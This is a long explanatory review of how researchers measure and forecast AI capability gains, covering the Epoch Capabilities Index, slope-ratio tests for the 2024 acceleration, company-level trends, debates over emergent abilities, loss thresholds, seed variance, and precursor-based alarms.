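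Only a large jump stands out from the noise in these scores. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the best earlier model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. The older kind of model was improving by about 6 points a year, so the expected score for a new leader was about 131.4. The estimate for o1-mini is 136.6, and even the bottom of its interval, 133.0, is above the expected score. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, is a more typical case. It scored 161.7, against 160.4 expected from its predecessor's trend, but its interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so it could have been well ahead of the trend or slightly behind it. Record scores are also probably somewhat too high, because a model is more likely to set a record when noise raises its score.

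The o1-mini jump is clearer now than it could have been when the model came out, because later tests have sharpened the estimate. According to the release dates that Ho and colleagues list, 17 of their benchmarks did not exist at the time. Such later evidence is more useful for studying past jumps than for warning of new capabilities.

Estimates also change when the program refits the whole table. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the scores Epoch AI calculated for an analysis ending in December 2025, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the later scores. Both differences are well within the error, although people discuss two-point gaps when models are released.

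### Looking for a bend in the trend

A jump concerns one model, but researchers can use many models to look for a trend break. Suppose that the best index score in five successive years was 100, 108, 116, 131 and 146. The best-fitting straight line rises by 11.5 points a year, but the scores are 2.8 points above it in the first and last years and 4.2 points below it in the third. Two lines that meet in the third year fit the scores exactly, with slopes of 8 and then 15 points a year. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives a slope ratio of about 1.9.

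In general, for a bend at time $\tau$, the researcher fits

$$y = a + b_1 t + (b_2 - b_1)\max(0,\, t - \tau)$$

and the slope ratio is $b_2/b_1$. The program tries many values of $\tau$ and keeps the one that leaves the smallest errors. Because two lines can never fit worse than one, the researcher also needs some penalty for the extra flexibility, or a minimum ratio that counts as an acceleration.

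Anthropic uses a variant for its own models. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a version with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, in which Anthropic's researchers split the series at an earlier model. The choice of that model explains the wide range of ratios in the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly such a method could detect a real acceleration. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years and 30 benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers keep only scores between 5% and 95%. At the start of 2027, capability begins to grow twice as fast. The program estimates the capabilities from the scores alone, fits two lines to the leading models and flags an acceleration if the slope ratio passes a threshold.

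With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the alarm came within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so it may be slower if one company pulls ahead first.

These conditions make an acceleration easier to detect. The simulated scores come from the same logistic formula that the program fits, with one number for each model's capability, so the simulation can't test what happens when the formula is wrong or when models specialise. New benchmarks of suitable difficulty keep arriving. The simulated acceleration also starts abruptly at a single point, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

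The bigger problem is false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose someone initially sees a 10% chance that progress has just doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm would raise that chance to only about 23%. With so many false alarms, some of the fast detections were probably luck. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

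### The acceleration of 2024

On real data, the paper's method found a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio was 1.95, just below the researchers' chosen threshold of 2, so the acceleration that the method is now best known for did not count as a detection.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, keeping only the 17 that set a new record. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Two lines fit the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the data, 90% of the ratios fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

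The April 2024 estimate is odd because the usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, and the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after the whole of that range. The method may be responsible for the early date. It requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump and will instead place the change in slope earlier. If the slope changed from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024 and there was also a 5-point jump, the two lines would meet about seven and a half months before the jump, in late January. The method could therefore give an estimate of April 2024 even if nothing special happened that month.

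Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), avoids this restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It judged each curve by how well it predicted later models that had been held back. On the first three measures, the best overall choice was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on particular measures, so it is unclear from the data whether there was a single break or a continuing acceleration.

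WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. An index used as a warning can therefore accelerate because models improved quickly at a single family of related skills.

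### Separate trends for separate companies

The record-setting models come from different companies, so the overall trend can bend even if no single company's does. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread on the forum LessWrong, argued that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI sped up, overtook everyone else and so set the overall trend. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024 but did in late 2025, also with a slope ratio of about 2, and Anthropic then caught up. On this reading, the two companies each doubled their speed once, at different times, rather than the whole field doubling its speed twice.

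The scores published by Epoch AI broadly support this. OpenAI's best score rose by only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, though starting from GPT-4, itself a big step forward, makes that rate look especially low. The score then jumped by 7.6 points in five weeks with o1-mini, and rose by nearly 16 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best score barely changed pace, rising by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 13 a year from there to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

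The evidence for Anthropic's later break is weaker. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company's best public score rose at 22 points a year, 1.8 times the average rate from Claude 2 to Sonnet 4.5. If the period ends instead at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.3. These ratios are cruder than a fitted line because they use only the first and last models of each period, but a line fitted to so few points would also depend heavily on individual models.

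Anthropic's internal data are more complete, but outsiders can see little of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI systems helping with the research.

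Nostalgebraist's more mundane explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, but puts AI's share of the speedup at about 80% by October 2026. So the two accounts disagree less about what started the break than about what has kept progress fast since.

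Others have questioned the size or cause of the change in slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a one-off jump at the arrival of the larger Mythos models, which lowers the slope ratio to 1.63. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more computers to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling effective labour alone therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, and doubling research compute as well raises that factor to 2. After adjusting for the extra compute, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half.

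For forecasting dangers, whether a jump exceeds the company's own trend or the overall record matters more than what caused it. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, a very large step for Anthropic in twelve days, but only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. Such a jump could mean that Anthropic's models now have abilities its rival's models already had. To look for signs of an ability that no earlier model had, the right comparison is with the best earlier model from any company. The company's own trend is more useful for deciding whether its previous safety tests still apply.

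### Whether the scale has equal steps

A slope ratio makes sense only if a point at the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the top. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argued in 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has this property, and that an apparent acceleration may therefore be a product of the scale.

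Lewis thinks that benchmark scores do little more than rank models, as exam scores rank pupils. If three pupils score 3, 4 and 6 out of 10, the third is probably the best at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that the gap in ability between the second and third is twice the gap between the first and second. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, a difference of ten degrees is the same size wherever it occurs.

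The ECI's apparently equal steps come from the logistic curve. If the best score rises by 8 points a year until it reaches 128 and by 15 a year afterwards, we could define a new scale on which each point above 128 counts as only 8/15 of a point. The models would keep the same order, but progress would be a straight line, with a slope ratio of 1. The only objection to the new scale is that every benchmark's curve would have a kink at 128, where the logistic formula gives a smooth S. That is a reason to prefer the ECI, but it reflects a preference for simple curves and doesn't tell us anything new about intelligence.

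Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%. The fit was about equally good, with the straight lines explaining 86.8% of the variance and the logistic curve 86.4%. Swapping one reasonable curve for another probably changes the fine details more than the broad trend, as Lewis accepts.

The more damaging part of the argument is that the benchmarks themselves changed just as reasoning models arrived. People design benchmarks to tell apart the models they have or expect soon, and around 2024 they produced many new tests, mainly of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. On a steep test, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. The formula's steepness term is meant to correct for this, but it does so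 reliably only if every benchmark follows the same shape of curve. The new tests may also have tilted the index towards whatever reasoning models do best.

METR's time horizons, which seem to confirm the 2024 acceleration independently, may have the same flaw. The shortest tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects that require many correct steps in a row. A small improvement in the reliability of each step greatly improves the chance of finishing a long project, so scores should climb faster once models move from the short tasks to the long ones. METR's trend steepens at roughly that point. Lewis considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

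Checks on the choice of benchmarks only partly answer the objection. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times with random subsets of benchmarks, and the yearly rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the refits. They also found that models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers had published than on benchmarks those developers had ignored, a difference that could easily be chance. But if the whole collection leans towards reasoning, random subsets will too.

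The company trends are a better test of whether the scale is stretched. If points above about 129 were easier to gain than points below, every company's line should bend upwards there. OpenAI's line did, but Anthropic's models went from 130 to 147 between June 2024 and September 2025 at close to their old rate, and any break in their trend came near the top of that range. No single rescaling could straighten both lines. An index tilted towards reasoning could still explain much of the pattern, because it would favour whichever company adopted the new training methods first. In that case the models really changed, but the index overstates how general the change was.

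Lewis's objection doesn't affect the models' release dates or their order, at least where the gaps between scores are larger than the error. Dates and order can therefore be used to measure a jump without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal. No non-reasoning model scored above o1-mini until GPT-4.5, more than five months later, and this holds under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. However, the length of such a lead is known only after other models catch up.

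Comparisons of level also remain valid if the scale is stretched. A developer can look up which dangerous abilities appeared in models scoring above, say, 155, and test for them in any new model that reaches that level. Stretching the scale would change the cutoff but not which models are above it. A rule requiring extra tests whenever a model gains 5 points on its predecessor is less reliable, because 5 points may be a much bigger change at one end of the scale than at the other.

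## Scaling studies and training experiments: do new abilities arrive without warning?

A developer can use an index score to look up what earlier models at the same level could do, but this only covers abilities that some earlier model had. Forecasting a completely new ability depends on how abilities arrive. If they build up gradually, careful testing should catch them early, but if they appear abruptly and at unpredictable points, even a well-measured joint jump might be of little use for predicting them. Researchers have argued about which pattern holds since 2022, first by comparing finished models of different sizes and later by training hundreds of small models and tracking how they learn.

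### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it, because loss falls regularly as they add parameters, data and compute. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with particular skills, which can appear abruptly. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, those with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion.

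Ganguli's group compared a model's loss to climate and its individual skills to weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day, and loss is an average over an enormous range of text. Any one skill contributes so little to that average that it can change quickly without visibly affecting it. The group warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. They also noted that people can miss an ability until someone happens to give the model the right input, in which case the ability may have grown gradually before its sudden discovery.

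A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays near the level of random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it. These are some of their examples:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared | Training compute (operations) |
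|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling which sense a word has in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

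The last example shows that experts could misjudge what larger models would be able to do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on WiC, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and more scale.

Smaller models can also have abilities that larger ones lack. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, performed close to chance. A safety rule based on parameter counts would have missed all 14 cases. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason for PaLM's advantage.

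Under this definition, one can't predict an emergent ability by extrapolating *the same* ability from smaller models, but scores on other tasks might still predict it. The listed examples aren't enough to tell whether they do, partly because developers had trained so few very large models. Several GPT-3 abilities "appeared" at 175 billion parameters because the next smaller model had only 13 billion.

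### The objection that sudden jumps come from the scoring

The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a task requires $L$ correct steps in a row, that the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that errors are independent. The chance of completing the whole task is

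$$P(\text{success}) = p^L$$

If the task needs ten steps, raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the success rate from about 3% to about 60%. The longer the task, the later and steeper the rise:

| Accuracy per step | 3-step task | 10-step task | 30-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 34% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

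Small tests exaggerate the effect further. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such tasks, it would score zero about 91% of the time, and a reader would conclude that it lacked the ability entirely.

The GPT-3 addition scores look much less surprising on this account. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, success rates of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy still rises a lot, but the last step, from 43% to 93%, covers a thirteenfold increase in model size.

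Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of scoring. One gave credit only if the output exactly matched the target, and the other only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability. That percentage would be more informative if we knew what share of all the tasks used these two methods. They also deliberately produced a sudden jump in image models, which nobody thought had emergent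 abilities, by counting a model as successful only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They measured loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved while the ordinary scores were still flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. They also noted that many of their examples were classification tasks, where the model gives one answer and has no long chain of steps to get wrong.

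For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer's group switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the answers, just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On a question with four options, spreading the probability evenly gives a score of 0.75, while putting all of it on a wrong option gives 2 (lower is better).

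Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts of the analysis, not that language models never have them. This is roughly where the debate stands in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some cases, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions under continuous scoring and in models' internal representations.

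### Why gradual progress can still be a surprise

Even if Schaeffer's account were right about every dangerous ability, those abilities would not necessarily be easy to see coming. If a cyberattack fails unless all ten steps work, the strict score is the one that measures the harm. The rise from 3% to 60% is then a real change in what the model can do for an attacker, although its underlying skill improved smoothly.

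Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers tend to find the smooth measure after they have seen the jump. To use the measure as a warning, they would have to know beforehand which steps the harmful task involves and how to give partial credit for them.

Even then, small measurement errors grow quickly with the number of steps. If a tester estimates per-step accuracy at 0.90 but the true value could be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.93, the success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 48% on a ten-step task and from 1.5% to 11% on a thirty-step task. Assuming that the steps are independent adds uncertainty. A model will do better than the formula predicts if it notices and repairs its own mistakes, and worse if one mistake spoils everything after it.

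A model can also become dangerous earlier than its ordinary score suggests. DeepMind's report notes that models often produce at least one correct answer to a complex task when they get many attempts. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker has about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts and about a 95% chance in 100. Repeated attempts help most when failures take little effort and go unnoticed, as they may when an attacker is testing exploits on their own computer. They help much less when each failure takes weeks of laboratory work.

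The same arithmetic, however, gives a reason to watch ordinary benchmarks. In the table, a model with per-step accuracy of 0.9 completes the three-step task 73% of the time but the thirty-step task only 4% of the time. If many unrelated tasks depended on one shared level of reliability, the short ones would improve first, and joint gains on them would be a leading indicator of gains on the long ones. But this works only if reliability at algebra or reading carries over to hacking, which Schaeffer's experiments don't test because they examine one task at a time.

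### Tying abilities to a level of loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring a model's progress by its pretraining loss instead of its size. A small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a larger one trained briefly. If abilities depend on loss, the two should perform alike.

To check, they trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, testing a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 smaller models were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. They tested all the models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, common sense, exams and mathematical word problems.

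Models with the same loss performed similarly, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose smoothly from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9), then began to rise. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on two of those four using the probability of the correct answer and Brier scores, and the threshold remained. Brier scores improved before the threshold but never became better than 0.75, which a model can get by giving every answer equal probability.

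This is a serious reply to Schaeffer, but it is narrower than it first looks. Two of the four benchmarks were collections of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. The other two were the same word problems in English and in translation. The shared threshold of 2.2 is therefore closer to agreement between two kinds of task than four. The continuous scoring also covered only the exams, so the jump on the multi-step word problems could still result from the arithmetic of $p^L$.

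Part of the rise in exam scores might also come from models learning to handle MMLU's multiple-choice format, which other researchers have found makes scores jump. But when Du's group tested models on RACE, a benchmark with a similar format, scores rose from the start. The group suspects that the difference arises because MMLU is harder, since its exams draw on a much wider range of knowledge, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

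A more basic problem with using loss thresholds as warnings is that someone watching the loss fall to 2.3 would have had no reason to expect a sudden improvement at 2.2 unless an earlier model had already crossed it. The threshold also doesn't transfer well between laboratories, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. And Du and colleagues did not study the effects of later training, which they acknowledge can improve performance on the benchmarks that showed a threshold.

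### Different abilities from the same recipe

Most scaling studies train only one model of each size, because large models are expensive. When an ability appears in a larger model, these studies can't show whether it came from the model's size or from chance in that training run. Each run starts from random settings determined by a number called the seed. Training the same model with many seeds shows how much the results depend on chance.

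Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably have reported a sudden emergent ability.

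The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored the models by the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which is a continuous measure, so strict scoring did not create them. In these experiments, then, the jump is real for each model, and the probability of a jump changes smoothly with model size.

They found something similar in larger, existing models. They took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset parts of its final layers to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero, worse than guessing, because they couldn't handle the format. With 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 reached roughly the level of guessing or better. A version three times as large reached that level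 with only 10%.

For loss-based warnings, the most important result is that the training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 copies, while the loss on MMLU questions formed separate clusters. The training loss didn't reveal which copies had the ability. Du's finding that equal loss means equal performance seems to hold on average but break down near the point where an ability appears, which is where forecasters most need it. However, most of what these copies gained or lost was the ability to answer in the right format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about deep knowledge than its benchmark might suggest.

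In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when skills arrive during training, rather than the final result. They used five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The skills were simple ones, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and working out who received something in a sentence. They counted a skill as having arrived when the model's most probable next token was the correct one.

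Different runs learned the same skill at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs learned the repetition task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. After the earliest part of training, these copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training.

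Baherwani's group also traced the change to some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point. These heads spread their attention widely just before a skill appeared and focused on the right tokens just after. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version of the model into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the skill. This suggests that most of the other machinery was already in place but was of little use until the heads focused on the right tokens, which would explain why so little progress was visible beforehand.

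These are elementary skills in models far smaller than the ones people worry about, and luck may matter less in models much larger than a skill requires. But the leading models are always near the size required for whichever ability they are about to gain.

Even if we knew the probabilities exactly, we would still be very uncertain about when an ability will first appear. Suppose a company's next four models have independent chances of 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of having some dangerous ability. The ability is most likely to first appear in the third model, but the probability of that is only 38%. If five companies independently face the same odds, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them has the ability in the first generation, and a 90% chance by the second. A single company's record can therefore make an ability look further away than it is for the industry as a whole.

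### Looking for a warning inside the model

If test scores can stay flat until an ability arrives, the model may still change internally before then. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that "emergence" should refer to new internal organisation, whether or not any score jumps. Under that definition, researchers would need to examine the model's internal mechanisms to tell whether an ability had emerged.

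The best-understood example is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that this takes at least two attention heads working together. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, links each word to the one before it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the induction head uses those links to find what followed "Ada" the first time. Kendiukhov describes an earlier study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer gained this ability abruptly, and the previous-token heads developed first.

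Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether that order of events could be used for forecasting. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language full of repetitions, changing only the random seed. The ability counted as present once repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 units on two checks in a row, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecast was an alarm that went off when the score of a previous-token head passed a fixed level.

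The alarm came before the ability in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The rank correlation between alarm times and arrival times was 0.977, so runs with an early alarm almost always gained the ability early. Howe used 15 runs to set the width of the forecasts, then forecast a 300-step window for each of the other 15, and the ability arrived inside the window every time. Always guessing the middle of the range, without using the alarm, could have been off by as much as 875 steps.

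An alarm based on overall training loss, whose level Howe chose with hindsight to give it the best chance, had exactly the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. It ranked the runs well because it detected the ability as it arrived, which makes it close to a coincident indicator. Judged by correlation alone, the two alarms would have looked equally good.

Howe then tested for false alarms, which most of this literature has neglected. This requires runs in which the ability can't appear. Howe made 15, ten by removing all repetition from the language and five by giving the model only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because linking each word to the previous one served no purpose in the language without repetition. The precursor never formed in those ten runs, so they couldn't show whether it can form without the ability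 and cause a false alarm.

Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous word helped with ordinary prediction, and again removed the repetition that the ability depends on. This time the alarm went off falsely in all ten runs. A better rule required both the internal change and a slight improvement in the model's use of repetition at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability did appear, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. With only ten blocked runs, though, the true rate of false alarms could still be about one in four.

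The rule for timing also had to change. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability's arrival. But the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the time the ability took to arrive, about 84% across 80 runs. Multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 therefore gave a usable forecast, and this rule succeeded in all five runs of a fresh test. If the same proportion held for a large model that gained an ability on day 90 of training, the developer would have about two weeks' notice.

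There is no evidence yet that this result would hold for dangerous abilities in frontier models. The main experiments involved one ability, artificial languages and models that fit on a single graphics card. Howe chose an ability whose precursor earlier researchers had already found, and nobody has found an equivalent for writing exploits or planning a laboratory procedure. A developer would also need many comparable runs to set the alarm, including some in which the ability is blocked, while a frontier laboratory typically has one run of its largest model. The events do occur in the same order in public models from other families, which is encouraging, but those models can't be used to test how reliable the timing is across random seeds.

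### Where joint improvement fits in

None of these studies tests whether scores on unrelated tasks jumping together predicts a new ability. Those that look for a warning sign examine overall loss or a specific precursor.

Du's data come closest to a test of joint improvement. Eight of the twelve benchmarks, covering quite different skills, were rising before the other four began to improve. But the eight rose smoothly, with no obvious acceleration as loss approached 2.2, so anyone watching for a joint jump would have had no warning. The level of the eight scores would have been more useful, since a given level corresponds to a given loss, but only to someone who already knew where the threshold was. This favours predicting abilities from score levels over raising an alarm at sudden gains, although these models differed mainly in how much training they had. The experiment did not include a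 real joint jump of the kind a new training method might cause.

A hypothesis from the physicist Eric Michaud and colleagues, which Schaeffer's and Baherwani's groups both discuss, suggests why such a jump might still matter. It holds that a model learns a very large number of small, separate skills, each of them abruptly. Overall loss would look smooth because it averages over all of them. Much as in Thomson's account of the general factor, a complex ability would draw on many of these small skills, and it would appear when the model had learned the last one required.

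Suppose a dangerous ability needs four more small skills, and an ordinary new model has a 30% chance of learning each one. The chance that it learns all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a better training method doubles the chance to 60% for every kind of skill, the chance of learning all four rises to about 13%. The same method would raise scores on many unrelated benchmarks at once, so in this example a joint jump would mean that the dangerous ability had become 16 times as likely, but it would still be a false alarm 87% of the time. If the method helped only with skills that benchmarks happen to measure, the same joint jump would occur with no change in the danger.

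Researchers could use small models to find out which of these is closer to the truth. Baherwani's group followed several skills in the same Pythia runs, but analysed each skill separately. If models that learned one skill unusually early also tended to learn the others early, compared with models of the same size trained on the same data with different seeds, then progress on some skills would help predict progress on the rest. Researchers could then use Howe's method to measure how much warning these predictions give and how often they are wrong.

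## Forecasting tests: how well general scores predict a particular ability

Researchers have already run a simpler test on finished models, in which they hide a model's score on one task and predict it from the model's other scores. The results support the claim that the other scores add information only if these predictions are more accurate than predictions from release date or compute alone.

### From eight benchmarks to one curve

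A developer usually releases a model in only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a curve with any confidence. Pooling models from different developers gives more points, but some developers train much more capable models with the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) works around both problems using 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that share a training recipe and differ in size.

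They began with scores on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. Principal component analysis reduced the eight scores to three. The first component held nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together held about 97%. Let $S_m$ stand for the three component scores of model $m$. The method then has two steps:

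$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

In the first step, $C_m$ is the model's training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how well family $f$ turns compute into capability. In the second, $Y_m$ is the model's accuracy on a further task, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task but not on the family. Ruan and colleagues therefore assume that families differ only in efficiency. Under this assumption, two models with the same component scores should do equally well on a new task, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

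To put all the models on one scale, they worked out how much compute Meta's Llama-2 family would have needed to reach the same level. For a task that involves unscrambling words, the fitted formula was

$$Y = \sigma(2.00 \log_{10} C - 6.11)$$

with $C$ in units of $10^{21}$ operations. Llama-2 7B, the smallest in its family, has a $C$ of 84, and the formula gives it an accuracy of about 9%. Ten times as much compute gives 44%, and a hundred times as much gives 85%. Someone who saw only a model at 9% and another at 85% might well call this a sudden new ability.

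Ruan and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicting the scores of the other 30. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by fitting only to models that used at most a quarter of that compute. Predictions based on the component scores were much better than those based on compute. In several cases they showed roughly where accuracy would start to rise sharply, even though the models used for fitting scored only slightly above guessing. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, and the curves still predicted well.

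This is good evidence that an ability can be emergent on Wei's definition and still be predictable from other scores. But estimating $\beta$ requires a test for the ability and a few models that score above chance on it, so the method can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

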